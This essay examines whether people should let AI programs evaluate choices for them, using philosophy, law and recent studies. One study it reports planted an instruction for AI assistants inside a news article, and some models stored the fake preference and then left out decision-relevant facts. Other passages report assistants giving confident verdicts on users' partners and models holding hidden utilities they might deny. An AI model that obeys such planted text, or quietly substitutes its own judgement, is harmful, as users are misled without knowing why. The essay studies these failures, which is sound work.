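On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the document that describes how it wants its models to behave. In its announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company says models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement where instructions give no answer. The document is now built around five values. One of them, human agency, means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

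*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's new passage on paternalism. According to the passage, a model fails its users if it follows instructions only literally or seeks immediate approval, but it substitutes its own judgement for theirs if it privately decides what they "really" want. OpenAI's solution is for the model to consider how the user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think again, and to raise these points where appropriate. If a user is about to send an angry email, for example, the model can mention that they may regret it. It should not treat its forecast of what they will eventually want as "a decision the user has already made".

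Of the five standards, the Spec leaves authority with the person's instructions and uses considered preference only to decide what to bring to her attention. That order seems right whenever a program can ask, because a prediction of Anna's considered preference may be wrong and asking her is usually much less trouble than a mistake. This order also rules out the strong form of Kahneman's proposal, in which the program would replace her because it chooses better.

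Anthropic takes a similar position in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. It asks Claude to care about users' long-term well-being without being paternalistic, and to generally favour a person's autonomy over their welfare when they want help with something legal that endangers only themselves.

Some limits apply whatever the user wants. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) already committed the company to not allowing its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy, and Mowshowitz reports that these principles have not changed. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) explains that most other rules are defaults that users and developers can alter. Anna could therefore presumably ask for more paternalism, such as by telling the assistant to hold any angry email until morning. If it then refused to send one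 at midnight, it would be following her earlier instruction instead of her later one.

These documents describe what the companies want, and their products may behave differently. Constantin reports that OpenAI admits its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance in hard cases.

Delegation is one of the hard cases because the rule about the angry email relies on the user being present to answer. If Anna lets a program handle ten small purchases a week, it must either interrupt her each time, which defeats the purpose, or act on predictions of what she would want. Her general instruction can authorise those predictions for groceries, but it is much less clear that it covers a purchase she has never considered, or one the program predicts she would object to at first and agree to later.

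## Arguments that evaluation belongs to people

If Anna freely lets a program evaluate outcomes for her and can take the task back whenever she likes, the charge of paternalism mostly no longer applies. Some critics would still object because they think a machine cannot evaluate anything, so the program would be giving her something else that is only called evaluation. Others accept that a machine might evaluate well but think she should do it herself anyway.

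Whether evaluation belongs to people depends largely on what "evaluate" means. A program evaluates as a proxy if it works out how good an outcome would be for a person by that person's own standards, and Kahneman's argument requires only this kind of evaluation. A program evaluates on its own account if the outcome is good or bad to the program itself.

### Whether a machine can evaluate

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote one of the first chatbots, ELIZA, in the 1960s. It imitated a psychotherapist, mostly by turning the user's sentences into questions. According to Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he was startled by how quickly and deeply people became involved with it. In a 1976 book he distinguished deciding from choosing. As Just Tech's *Computer Power and Human Reason* summarises it, deciding is calculation, which somebody could eventually program, while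 choosing comes from judgement, which also takes in non-mathematical things such as emotions. Weizenbaum refuses to call a computer's decision a judgement, because it is a logical process "which could have only one outcome" (quoted in Berry's *Judging Computation*, 2024).

Kahneman saw this consistency as an advantage. People usually want the same facts to lead to the same verdict, so reaching only one verdict is hardly a failure of judgement in itself. A program can also act as a proxy when emotions are involved. How much Anna would miss her parents if she moved abroad is a fact about Anna, and a program can give it weight without having emotions itself.

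Weizenbaum relied less on what computers cannot do than this distinction suggests. He saw no way to set a limit on how intelligent a computer could in principle become, and he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and sometimes get them right. He objected that they would do so on grounds that "no human being should be willing to accept". He argued that since nobody knew how to make computers wise, nobody should give them tasks that demand wisdom. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), he also thought that people know some things only through having a human body, or through other people treating them as human.

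The objection about grounds is strongest when someone else must live with the verdict. A defendant, for example, can demand reasons from a judge. When Anna chooses for herself, a good record may be reason enough to trust the program, as it is with a weather forecast. But the program may still be inaccurate, because it may miss what Anna has learned from her body and her upbringing unless that shows up in her choices or somebody has put it into words.

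Other critics say that only a being with something at stake can find an outcome good or bad. The philosopher John Haugeland wrote in 1979 that the trouble with computers is that they "don't give a damn". Wang (2025) makes a similar point about language models in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. A model can give a sensible verdict on whether to spend a holiday in Lisbon or Barcelona, but it has no desire for seafood or good weather, so Wang doubts that it is making a choice.

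This may well be right about a machine evaluating on its own account, but people often use proxies who have nothing at stake. An executor may gain nothing from dividing an estate well, and clients usually prefer an adviser with no stake in the outcome. Still, a stake is a useful safeguard. Someone who will live in a flat has a strong reason to notice that the bedroom faces a railway line, but a program has no such reason, so somebody has to check its work.

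Perhaps only Anna can know what an experience is like for her. The philosopher Thomas Nagel argued in 1974 that we could not learn what it is like to be a bat from any amount of objective knowledge about bats, and Mill's claim about self-knowledge is an earlier, related idea. But a proxy only has to estimate how good Anna will find an experience, which requires less knowledge. A doctor who has never had chemotherapy can tell a patient which side effects other patients minded most.

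Anna has the advantage of knowing what an experience is like for her only if she has already had it. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people cannot know what having a first child will be like for them until they have one, and that it may also change what they want. If Paul is right, Anna has no such advantage over the program when the experience is new to her, and the program may at least have reports from thousands of parents.

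### Options on a par

Another argument is that some choices have no better option for a proxy to find. The philosopher Ruth Chang holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. Chang's *Human in the Loop!* gives the examples of becoming a physician or an architect, and of living in the country or the city. The options in each pair are very different, and each is better in some respects, but they are roughly as valuable overall. In an interview, Cherwell's *Ruth Chang* (2026), she says that ethics, law and economics all wrongly assume that one value must be better than, worse than or equal to another, as is true of lengths and weights.

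Her main evidence is the small-improvement test. Suppose Anna has two job offers, one teaching near her parents (T) and one doing research abroad (R). After long thought she finds neither better. The school then adds $500 a year to its offer (T+). She would rather have T+ than T, but the extra money does not settle whether to teach or do research. If she had a utility function u, it would have to satisfy three conditions:

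- u(T) = u(R), because neither original offer is better.
- u(T+) > u(T), because more pay is better.
- u(T+) = u(R), because the extra pay does not make teaching better than research.

No numbers can satisfy all three conditions, because the first two make u(T+) greater than u(R) and the third makes them equal. Changing the scale doesn't help, since the argument uses only their order.

Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, sets out Chang's answer to the objection that Anna simply doesn't know which job is better. Someone who has tasted both apple pie and lemon sorbet knows everything relevant about how much they enjoy each, but may still find neither tastier. Adding whipped cream may improve the pie without making it tastier than the sorbet. The lack of a common unit doesn't explain the difficulty alone, because few people would struggle to choose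 between watching television and falling in love, even though nothing measures both.

The test is less decisive than it looks, because noise can produce the same pattern. Suppose the two jobs are exactly equal in value, the extra $500 is worth 1 point to Anna, and her choices follow the earlier logit formula with s = 5. She would then choose the improved teaching job over research only 55% of the time, and distinguishing this reliably from a coin toss would take roughly 800 choices. Chang can reply that the test concerns what Anna judges after careful thought, not what she picks. But ignorance is easiest to rule out in small matters such as desserts, where people may not be able to detect fine differences in their own enjoyment. The claim that $500 would not decide the choice is much more convincing for careers, but nobody knows how either career would turn out.

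Wang reports that most philosophers who work on the question think such choices can be hard even for someone with full information, while a minority attribute all the difficulty to ignorance. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also cites two experimental studies that found evidence of gaps in people's preferences. It seems likely that some options are on a par, though probably fewer than feel that way at first.

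### Settling a choice by commitment

Chang thinks that when the reasons supplied by the facts do not settle a choice, people can create new ones by committing themselves. If Anna commits to being near her parents, she gains a new reason to take the teaching job. She could instead drift, taking a job intentionally but without committing to it. Goodman concludes that machines cannot resolve such choices, and calls it "unconscionable" to delegate those that also involve deciding what matters to us.

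On this view, even a perfect forecast could not replace a commitment. A program might correctly predict that Anna would commit to teaching, but she doesn't have the reason her commitment would create until she makes it. This goes further than the problem of the missing criterion, where the right answer may exist but nobody can check it, because here there is no right answer until Anna commits.

However, she would not necessarily get a worse outcome if the program chose. Neither job is better before she commits herself, so the program cannot pick the wrong one. She would lose her own part in settling the question, but even that loss may be partial, since people often commit themselves to a town or an occupation they first came to by accident. Goodman presents this argument as showing a limit on what machines can do, but it works better as a reason for people to keep certain choices for themselves.

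Parity would also explain why switching between options of similar value need not be a mistake. Most people in Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment wanted to be consistent, but this also fits Chang's account, because someone who has committed herself will usually choose the same way next time.

Repeated switching can still do harm. Suppose Anna accepts the improved teaching offer, swaps it for the research job, and then swaps that for the original teaching offer. Each swap is permissible because the research job is on a par with both teaching offers, but she ends up with the same teaching job for $500 a year less. A program could prevent this by recording the options she has given up and never choosing anything worse than one of them.

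### Flagging hard choices and returning them

Chang expects machines to keep making choices for people, and proposes that they should recognise hard choices and ask for human input on them. She now leads a project at Oxford to develop machines that do this, with a British government grant, according to *The Parity Model*, from Oxford's Faculty of Law.

Wang argues that standard methods cannot identify hard choices. One method adds up each option's merits using fixed weights, so one option always comes out better or the two come out equal. Another, Pareto optimisation, discards only options that some alternative matches or beats on every count, so the remaining options can include easy choices as well as hard ones. As a possible solution, Wang suggests giving a program several sets of weights, each a reasonable way to balance the person's aims. The program chooses an option if all the sets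 favour it, and otherwise flags the choice as hard.

Suppose Anna could reasonably give closeness to her family between 40% and 60% of the weight, and the rest to how interesting the work is.

| Job | Closeness (0–100) | Interest (0–100) | Score with 40% on closeness | Score with 60% on closeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abroad | 40 | 95 | 73 | 62 |
| Teaching | 90 | 50 | 66 | 74 |
| Teaching, slightly more interesting | 90 | 55 | 69 | 76 |
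| Teaching, much more interesting | 90 | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Office job next door to her parents | 95 | 20 | 50 | 65 |

The two sets of weights rank the research and teaching jobs differently, so the program returns that choice to Anna. Making the teaching job slightly more interesting does not change this, as Chang's test requires, but making it much more interesting ranks it above the research job under both sets. The program can reject the office job without asking her, because the original teaching job scores higher under both sets. Pareto optimisation would have kept the office job because it is the closest to her parents.

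So a program can represent a preference that no single number fits, but the right range of weights is hard to find. Research and teaching tie when closeness has about 47% of the weight. If the range ran from 50% to 60%, the program would return only teaching, with no sign that the choice was hard. If the range were wide enough, it would return almost every option.

Anna's past choices may not reveal the range because, as Wang notes, an arbitrary pick looks the same on the record as a preference. Wang also doubts that surveys would help, because few people can tell parity from indifference or uncertainty. That is a serious obstacle to training one program for everybody, but a program that serves Anna could prompt her to say how much more interesting the teaching would have to be to settle the matter. If she said about 12 points, the lower end of her range would be about 40%. Both her answer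 and the range estimated from it would be noisy.

A language model can already label a choice as hard. Wang regards this as predicting how people respond, very different from weighing the options. But accurately predicting which choices Anna would find hard is enough for a proxy to determine when to ask her.

Returning every hard choice to people would be impractical. Wang notes that a self-driving car may face many of them and cannot hand each one to the driver. Small choices may not be worth returning either. Wang thinks it entirely appropriate to pick arbitrarily between Lisbon and Barcelona, but not between joining a war of resistance and caring for one's mother. Chang says that the options in a hard choice never in themselves justify a coin toss, but a coin toss could still be justified for another reason, such as saving time. A sensible program would therefore return choices that are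 both hard and important. Once Anna had committed herself, it could apply her commitment to later cases. Similarly, Goodman says that people have to commit to one of several incompatible definitions of fairness before hiring software can apply it.

### When preferences stand in for values

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise a broader habit in AI research, which they call the preferentist approach. Its followers assume that people roughly maximise a utility function, that this function represents their values, and that an AI system serves a person by satisfying their preferences. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, reports that philosophers increasingly question whether a system that follows people's preferences also follows their values.

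Critics object that scoring each outcome with a single number leaves no room for options a person cannot rank, such as staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty or moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also object that a preference records which option Anna ranks higher but not why. If she leaves a sailing club because it treated a friend badly, a program that sees only her choices may infer that she no longer likes sailing. It would then steer her away from a friendlier sailing club and towards a tennis club that treats people just as badly.

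They propose modelling a human decision in three stages. The person rates the options by each value separately, combines the ratings where possible, and then acts on the resulting order, which may have gaps. The job table is a simple version of this, since it keeps closeness and interest apart until the weights combine them. They also mention giving each option a range of utilities instead of one number. But a program that compares only the ranges cannot make some easy comparisons. The original teaching job has a range of 66 to 74 and the slightly better version has a range of 69 to 76, so the ranges overlap even though the second job is plainly better.

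These are good reasons not to infer a person's values from their choices alone, but they are not reasons to reserve evaluation for people. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that language models may have learned roughly what words such as "helpful" and "honest" mean, and that other programs could build on this. They want an assistant to follow the standards of a good assistant rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences. Wang replies that such standards can conflict as well, so we would still face hard choices.

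### Competence and its limits

In 1979 the philosopher James Moor asked whether there are decisions that computers should never make. In a direct reply to Weizenbaum, he argued that the answer should depend on the computer's competence, which is an empirical question for each kind of decision. If a computer had a better record in psychiatric diagnosis than psychiatrists, it would be odd to reject its diagnoses because its grounds were unfamiliar.

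Moor's one exception was that people should keep the decisions about their basic goals and values, including which of them take priority. A good reason for this is that competence means success by some standard, so nobody can test whether a computer is competent to choose the standard without already having a standard.

Much of what Kahneman's program would do falls outside the exception. If Anna has decided that she cares more about size than location, a program that applies this to a hundred flats is not choosing her values. But the exception covers the choice between teaching and research, because she must decide how much her family matters compared with her work. The boundary is not sharp, since people often discover their priorities by making ordinary choices.

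### Being the author of one's life

The philosopher Joseph Raz described an autonomous person as part author of his or her own life. This suggests a reason for Anna to evaluate for herself even if a program would do it better. Her life is her own partly because it expresses her judgements about what matters, and it does that less if a program judges for her.

Jannik Zeiser's *Owning Decisions* (2024) develops a related worry by distinguishing accountability from attributability. People are accountable for a decision if others may blame or punish them for it, and the decision is attributable to them if it reflects their own value judgements. A person who relies on an AI tool may be fully accountable for a decision that reflects judgements she never made. Zeiser calls this an attributability gap. The gap is clearest when the tool recommends an action, but it can also arise when the tool only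 supplies information. If a website rates an apartment 82 out of 100 for "liveability", for example, somebody has already decided how to weigh noise against parks.

The best reply is that an accurate proxy uses Anna's own weights, so its choice reflects her values, possibly better than the choice she would make on a bad day. The accounting students who picked out their own equations could recognise their values in a list of numbers. Anna can also exercise authorship by deciding which choices to hand over, as someone might let a friend plan a trip.

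The reply fails if the weights come from the supplier or from other customers, or if Anna could not recognise them as hers. It also fails for options on a par, because she has no settled judgement for the program to express. Authorship is therefore a strong reason for people to keep a fairly small number of important choices, but a weak reason to keep minor ones, such as which washing powder to buy.

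### Losing the skill

Evaluating well may take practice. The philosopher Shannon Vallor warned in 2015 of "moral deskilling", in which people who leave moral choices to machines lose the ability to make them. Someone who leaves some choices to a program might become worse at the ones they still make and less able to notice when the program goes wrong.

There is some evidence that skills decline in this way, though not yet for evaluation. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using an AI aid to look for bowel growths. In examinations without the aid, the doctors found growths in 28% of patients before it was introduced and 22% afterwards. The study did not assign doctors to the aid at random, so other changes may explain part of the drop. The result also may not extend to evaluation, because spotting a growth is a prediction with a right answer.

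Whether such a loss matters depends on how much Anna delegates. Suppose she chooses well 85% of the time and a program does so 90% of the time. After she starts delegating, her own rate falls to 75% for lack of practice. She gains 5 percentage points on each choice she hands over and loses 10 on each one she keeps. If all the choices matter equally, she benefits only by delegating more than two thirds of them. If the choices she keeps matter three times as much, she has to delegate more than six sevenths.

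This is a problem for the plan to return only hard, important choices, because she would face them with little recent practice. The program also learns from her choices, so its information about her goes out of date if she stops making them. She could avoid much of this by continuing to make some of the easy choices herself and comparing her answers with the program's. That takes time, but less than doing everything herself.

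### Answering for the result

Weizenbaum warned in 1972 that when a computer makes a decision, no human is responsible for it anymore, so nobody has a basis for challenging it. In one practical case, Lufthansa blamed its automated booking system when its fares rose after a rival went bankrupt in 2017. The head of the German cartel office replied that companies cannot hide behind algorithms.

In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) tested whether people can avoid punishment by delegating a task to a machine. In the experiment, 149 people in Germany solved ten visual puzzles. Each then chose whether their own answers or an agent's would determine another participant's bonus. For some, the agent was another person; for others, it was a program designed to make as many mistakes as the people in the room. The participants whose bonuses were at stake could raise or lower the decision-maker's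 pay by up to €4, and stated in advance what they would do after a success or a failure.

In the experiment, people rewarded decision-makers for a success about equally whether they had done the work themselves or delegated it to a person or a machine. After a failure, people treated those who had delegated to a machine significantly better than those who had delegated to a person. The decision-makers do not seem to have expected this, since they were not significantly more willing to delegate to a machine than to a person. The task had correct answers, so the experiment concerns blame for mistakes, not for bad evaluations. If anything, the temptation to avoid blame by delegating to a machine may be greater with evaluations, because they are harder to prove wrong.

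This is a serious argument against letting doctors, judges or employers delegate their evaluations of other people to a machine without taking responsibility for the results. The usual remedy is to hold whoever chose the machine responsible for what it does, as with a human subordinate. The argument is weak when Anna delegates a choice that affects only her, such as which museum to visit, because nobody else needs an explanation if the program chooses badly.

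### What the law reserves for people

Legal rules mostly restrict how organisations may use machines to decide about people, but leave adults free to use a program for their own choices.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects on someone. It allows them if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. When the basis is a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result. The rule therefore rests mainly on responsibility and the right to an answer. From December 2027 at the earliest, the EU's AI Act will also require people to oversee high-risk systems. The stated purpose of this oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, which is closer to Moor's concern with competence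 than to any view that evaluation is essentially human.

Some American states reserve certain professional decisions for people. Since 2025, California has allowed health insurers to refuse care as medically unnecessary only if a licensed physician or another qualified health professional makes the decision. In the same year, Illinois barred AI from making therapeutic decisions on its own, which is close to what Weizenbaum wanted. Both states were concerned with competence and with having a professional answer for the decision.

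Older law more clearly treats a few choices as valid only if the person concerned makes them. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, nobody in England and Wales may consent to marriage or sexual relations, or vote, on behalf of an adult who lacks the capacity to do so, even if a relative knows exactly what the person would have wanted. The same Act lets others make many medical and financial decisions for that person, so Parliament evidently did not think that people must do all evaluation themselves.

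## What has been observed when people hand evaluation over

The law mostly leaves adults free to let a program evaluate what is good for them, and many already do so in small ways. They usually use general assistants that have little information about them beyond what they type. They rarely use anything like Kahneman's program, which would learn one person's values from a long record of choices. Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 is therefore about general assistants.

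### Asking an assistant for a verdict

The largest study, *Who's in Charge?*, comes mainly from Anthropic. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements are "inauthentic to" her own values, or her actions do not fit those values. By values they mean lasting principles rather than passing preferences.

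A person's values are seldom clear from a transcript, so the researchers measured only the potential for such a result, meaning whether a conversation had features that could lead to it. A small model removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest. The rates for value judgements come from Anthropic's own summary of the study.

| Level | What the user does | How often |
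|---|---|---|
| Mild | Occasionally asks for an opinion on values, but keeps the final say | 1 in 70 |
| Moderate | Regularly asks for value judgements, such as whether she is a good person | 1 in 210 |
| Severe | Systematically leaves moral judgement to the assistant | 1 in 2,100 |

Together these make up about 2% of conversations. Users typically asked whether they had been wrong in an argument, or whether a partner was manipulative. Claude often replied with a firm verdict on someone's character, and users seldom pushed back. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, counting all three kinds, compared with less than 1% of those on software.

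The rate of severe cases is the least certain. Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels. Severe cases are also so rare that if Claude wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 5,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two fifths of the cases it rated severe.

The ratings also count handing over a judgment, whether or not the verdict fits the person's values. If Anna always relied on a program that accurately applied her own values, she would probably get a severe rating, even though she would not meet the researchers' definition of disempowered. Sharma and colleagues accept that deference is not harmful in itself, and suggest that a model with memory of a user's values might distort them less.

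The researchers looked for signs of actual harm, such as regret. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. In the cases of distorted actions, people had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted and then regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". The researchers found no such signs for value judgements, but this is weak evidence of safety, because people rarely come back to report a regret, and someone whose values had shifted might not notice. The data also can't show what users would have decided without Claude. A person who asked Claude about a quarrel might otherwise have asked a friend, who might have taken her side just as readily.

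Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time, so the researchers studied the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential of any kind rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It also rose within the riskiest topics, so a change in topics does not fully explain the increase. The increase roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it was gradual, and the kind of user who leaves ratings may also have changed.

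Users gave these conversations a thumbs up more often than average. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had gone on to act against their values or had adopted a value judgement that was not theirs. So a program that learned what is good for Anna from her immediate approval would learn to give her confident verdicts, including some she would later regret. The standard reward model that Sharma and colleagues tested on 360 invented prompts showed little of this fault, but it did not discourage such verdicts either.

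### Agents that choose for people

Other researchers have let programs make the choice itself. In *The Basic B**** Effect*, Matz, Klugescheid and colleagues (2025) measured how this affects variety. They call a person's choices distinctive if few other people make them, and diverse if they range widely.

Their first study used the records of 1,000 American Facebook users. For each user, OpenAI's GPT-4o picked one page from each of up to fifty pairs of Facebook pages that the user had followed. A generic agent had no information about the user, while a personalised one had the user's age and gender, ten other pages and a summary of the user's posts. Compared with a random pick from each pair, the agents' picks were less distinctive, by 0.21 standard deviations for the generic agent and 0.08 for the personalised one. The personalised agent narrowed the range of topics more than the generic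 one, by 0.31 against 0.21.

Some narrowing is almost certain with this comparison. Suppose 60% of the pages Ben follows are about sport and 40% are about music. Random picks keep that mixture. In 36% of pairs both pages are about sport, and 48% have one of each, so an agent that always prefers sport ends up with 84% sport. It has correctly identified Ben's main interest, but its choices resemble his less than random ones do. A program that removed noise by always following Ben's more frequent choice would produce the same result.

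The second study is more informative because people made fresh choices. In it, 348 people each picked ten to fifteen items from each of three lists, which contained 150 films, 150 books and 150 podcasts. Agents then picked the same number from the same lists. The personalised agent had a twenty-line summary of the person's past conversations with ChatGPT. The table shows how far the agents' choices differed from people's own, in standard deviations. Psychological diversity measures how different the chosen items are from one another.

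| Agent | Distinctiveness | Diversity of topics | Psychological diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | −2.20 | +0.29 | +0.29 |
| Personalised | +0.74 | No clear difference | −0.18 |

The generic agent gave everyone popular items, though from a slightly wider range. The personalised agent chose more unusual items than people chose for themselves, so the loss of distinctiveness in the first study does not occur with every personalised agent.

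However, an agent's unusual choices do not necessarily reflect the person's tastes. People with unusual or varied tastes were generally no more likely than others to get unusual or varied selections from their personalised agents. The agents preserved these differences much better when they saw what the person had chosen from the same list, especially if the agents picked everything at once. But agents with this information also chose a narrower range, and agents that picked one item at a time narrowed it further. These measures do not show whether people would have enjoyed the agents' selections more or less than their own.

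*Agentic Interactions*, by Imas, Lee and Misra, reports a marketplace experiment in which people wrote instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. The results were, if anything, more spread out than when people negotiated for themselves, and they depended heavily on who had written the instructions. An agent may therefore preserve differences between people if its instructions reflect the person well enough. But part of the wider spread could come from people who are bad at writing instructions.

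### A preference stored once

Many assistants now keep notes about their users to use in later conversations. These notes could bring an assistant closer to Kahneman's program, but they can also lead it to take over an evaluation that nobody asked it to make. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) put 100 everyday questions to five inexpensive models and changed only what their notes contained. Twenty of the questions, such as a choice between two types of life insurance, depended on the user's priorities. Two other models judged whether each answer picked an option without explaining the trade-off, and Cahyono counted only cases where both agreed that it did.

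In one condition, the notes recorded that the user liked short, simple answers. In another, the user had earlier asked for a summary of a news article that contained a planted instruction for AI assistants to remember that this user wanted very short answers without warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved the planted preference as the user's own every time.

Cahyono tested a remedy under a third, combined condition, in which the notes described the user as anxious and fond of short answers and the user also asked for simplicity. Without looking at the personality notes, the model first lists what the user must know. It then writes a short answer that includes those points. The last two columns are comparable only with each other.

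| Model | No preference stored | Short answers stored | Planted line | Combined condition | Combined, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0% | 33% | 95% | 60% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0% | 38% | 80% | 35% | 5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0% | 10% | 38% | 15% | 15% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0% | 15% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3% | 3% | 0% | 10% | – |

Gemini, given a note about brevity, was asked whether to take a train or a plane to Edinburgh with two young children. It recommended the train as better for the user's carbon footprint and usually easier with children, and gave no reasons to fly. None of the notes given to the models included an instruction to choose, and a user who sees only the answer cannot know that the note about brevity produced it.

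The remedy worked well for three models and made no difference to GLM, but the samples are small. Each percentage in the last two columns is based on twenty answers, so Gemini's 5% is a single answer, and the true rate behind its 38% could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 57%.

Not every one of these answers is a mistake, since someone who likes short answers may also be glad of a bare recommendation when little is at stake. The stronger complaint is that after the planted line, 93% of Gemini's answers and 84% of DeepSeek's left out a fact that could change the decision or protect the user. We still don't know whether this leads people to choose badly. When another model played the user and made plans from the answers, about 20% of its plans were harmful or uninformed, with or without the planted line. But that model could fill the gaps from its own knowledge, which many people could not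 do.

### What fills the gaps

A program that doesn't know Anna's priorities can still recommend something, sometimes by relying on a habit. Suppose Anna has ranked four concerts from best to worst as A, B, C and D, and a program must choose between a ticket for both A and D and a ticket for both B and C. Her ranking doesn't settle this. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, many questions of this kind. All four almost always chose the bundle with the single best item, even when it held only that item and the other bundle held twenty, and they seldom mentioned that they were making an assumption. Offering "not enough information" as an answer helped on some tasks, but it also led Claude to choose that answer for some questions that the ranking given did settle.

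Other gaps concern values in a fuller sense, such as how much risk is worth taking. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investments and told them nothing about the investor. Their formula for how good a model finds an investment is

V = μ − β × (σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return in per cent, σ is its standard deviation, and β measures dislike of risk. All twelve models disliked risk, but β ranged from 0.0031 to 0.0114.

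That difference is large enough to change the advice. Suppose Anna asks which of two funds to buy. One has an expected return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and the other 10% and 25%. Alibaba's Qwen 3 (8B) had the lowest β, which gives the funds scores of 5.6 and 7.8, so it picks the riskier one. Mistral's Ministral 3 (8B) had the highest, which gives them scores of 4.4 and 1.7, so it picks the safer one. Anna has told neither model how she feels about risk, so the advice she gets depends on which model she chose. Both are small models, and the versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini in the study had β values between theirs.

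Buchanan and Foster also trained one model towards two attitudes to risk they had picked in advance, and its choices matched both closely. A program can therefore use Anna's attitude instead of its default, as long as someone finds out what hers is.

Earlier research had found that models' defaults form a pattern. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models, the newest from GPT-4o's generation, to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, and fitted a utility function to each model's answers. The functions fitted the more capable models better, and those models' utilities were also more alike. Some of the values were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's answers implied that about ten American lives were worth one Japanese life, though the model might deny this preference if asked directly.

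These models are old now, and a forced choice between abstract outcomes may not predict what a model does when a user makes a real request. If the similarity persists, it would matter because the same defaults would apply wherever millions of people leave their preferences unstated, and changing supplier would not help much. The fourfold range in β suggests that models still differ, at least on risk.

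### Stated reluctance and observed use

Older research found that people resist machine evaluation even when it works well. In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray reported that people preferred human decision-makers in medicine, law, driving and war, even when the machine's decision turned out well. They objected less if the machine only gave advice. *Making Sense of Recommendations* (2019), by Yeomans and colleagues, comes closer to Kahneman's claim. A simple recommender system was better than friends and relatives at predicting which jokes people would find funny, yet people still preferred recommendations from a person, partly because they felt they understood how a person would choose.

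Reluctance still depends on the subject. In June 2025 the American polling organisation Pew Research Center surveyed about 5,000 adults on where AI should play a role. About three quarters accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather. Two thirds wanted it to have no role in judging whether two people could fall in love, and nearly three quarters wanted none in advising people about their faith. This split roughly matches the distinction between prediction and evaluation that Kahneman disagreed with, although judging whether two people could fall in love is also partly prediction.

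People nevertheless ask Claude about their relationships, and some of them accept its verdicts. This can be consistent with Pew's survey, which asked the general public what role AI should have. Someone may oppose an official role for AI in matchmaking but still want a second opinion after a quarrel. The people who ask Claude may also be mostly those who never objected. Relationship conversations with moderate or severe potential make up less than 1% of all conversations with Claude, so a small minority could account for them.

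It is also unclear how much of this use is delegation. In *The social consequences of AI delegation*, Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026) use "delegation" only when someone bases an important decision on a program's answer with little checking or thought of their own. They note that most studies measure what people intend or report, and few observe whether people rely on the answer. Younger people seem more willing to ask AI for guidance on important matters, but the evidence for this has the same limitation. *Choose Your Agent* (2026) distinguishes between an adviser, which makes recommendations; a coach, which comments on the person's own plan; and a delegate, which acts alone. A survey question about AI "helping" with decisions could refer to any of these.

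The clearest example of full delegation is Anthropic's *Project Deal*. It was small, and its volunteers were unusual in that they worked at an AI company. In December 2025, Claude interviewed employees about belongings they might sell, and agents then made all the deals for them. Practical Ecommerce reports that 69 people took part. According to The Decoder, fewer than half, 46%, would pay for such a service, even in this group. Stronger models got better deals, and people with weaker models did not notice that they had done worse. People's willingness to keep delegating is therefore poor evidence that a program serves them well.

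### What perfect knowledge of the person would fix

Many of these problems come from how little information current systems have about the person. *Beyond expert users (2026)* tested five models on a shopping benchmark and found that all recommended well when they had the user's full preferences from the start. None did as well when it had to learn those preferences through conversation, and access to the user's past ratings barely helped. Perfect information about Anna's values would solve only some of these problems.

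| Observation | With perfect knowledge of her values |
|---|---|
| A planted or misapplied note leads the program to choose for her | Disappears, if it acts on what it knows |
| The model's own attitude to risk fills a gap | Disappears |
| The program narrows the range of what she does | Mostly disappears, except for tastes she has yet to discover |
| The program condemns her partner after hearing one side | Remains, because facts are missing |
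| A stronger agent gets the better of hers | Remains |
| She does less of the evaluating herself | Remains |

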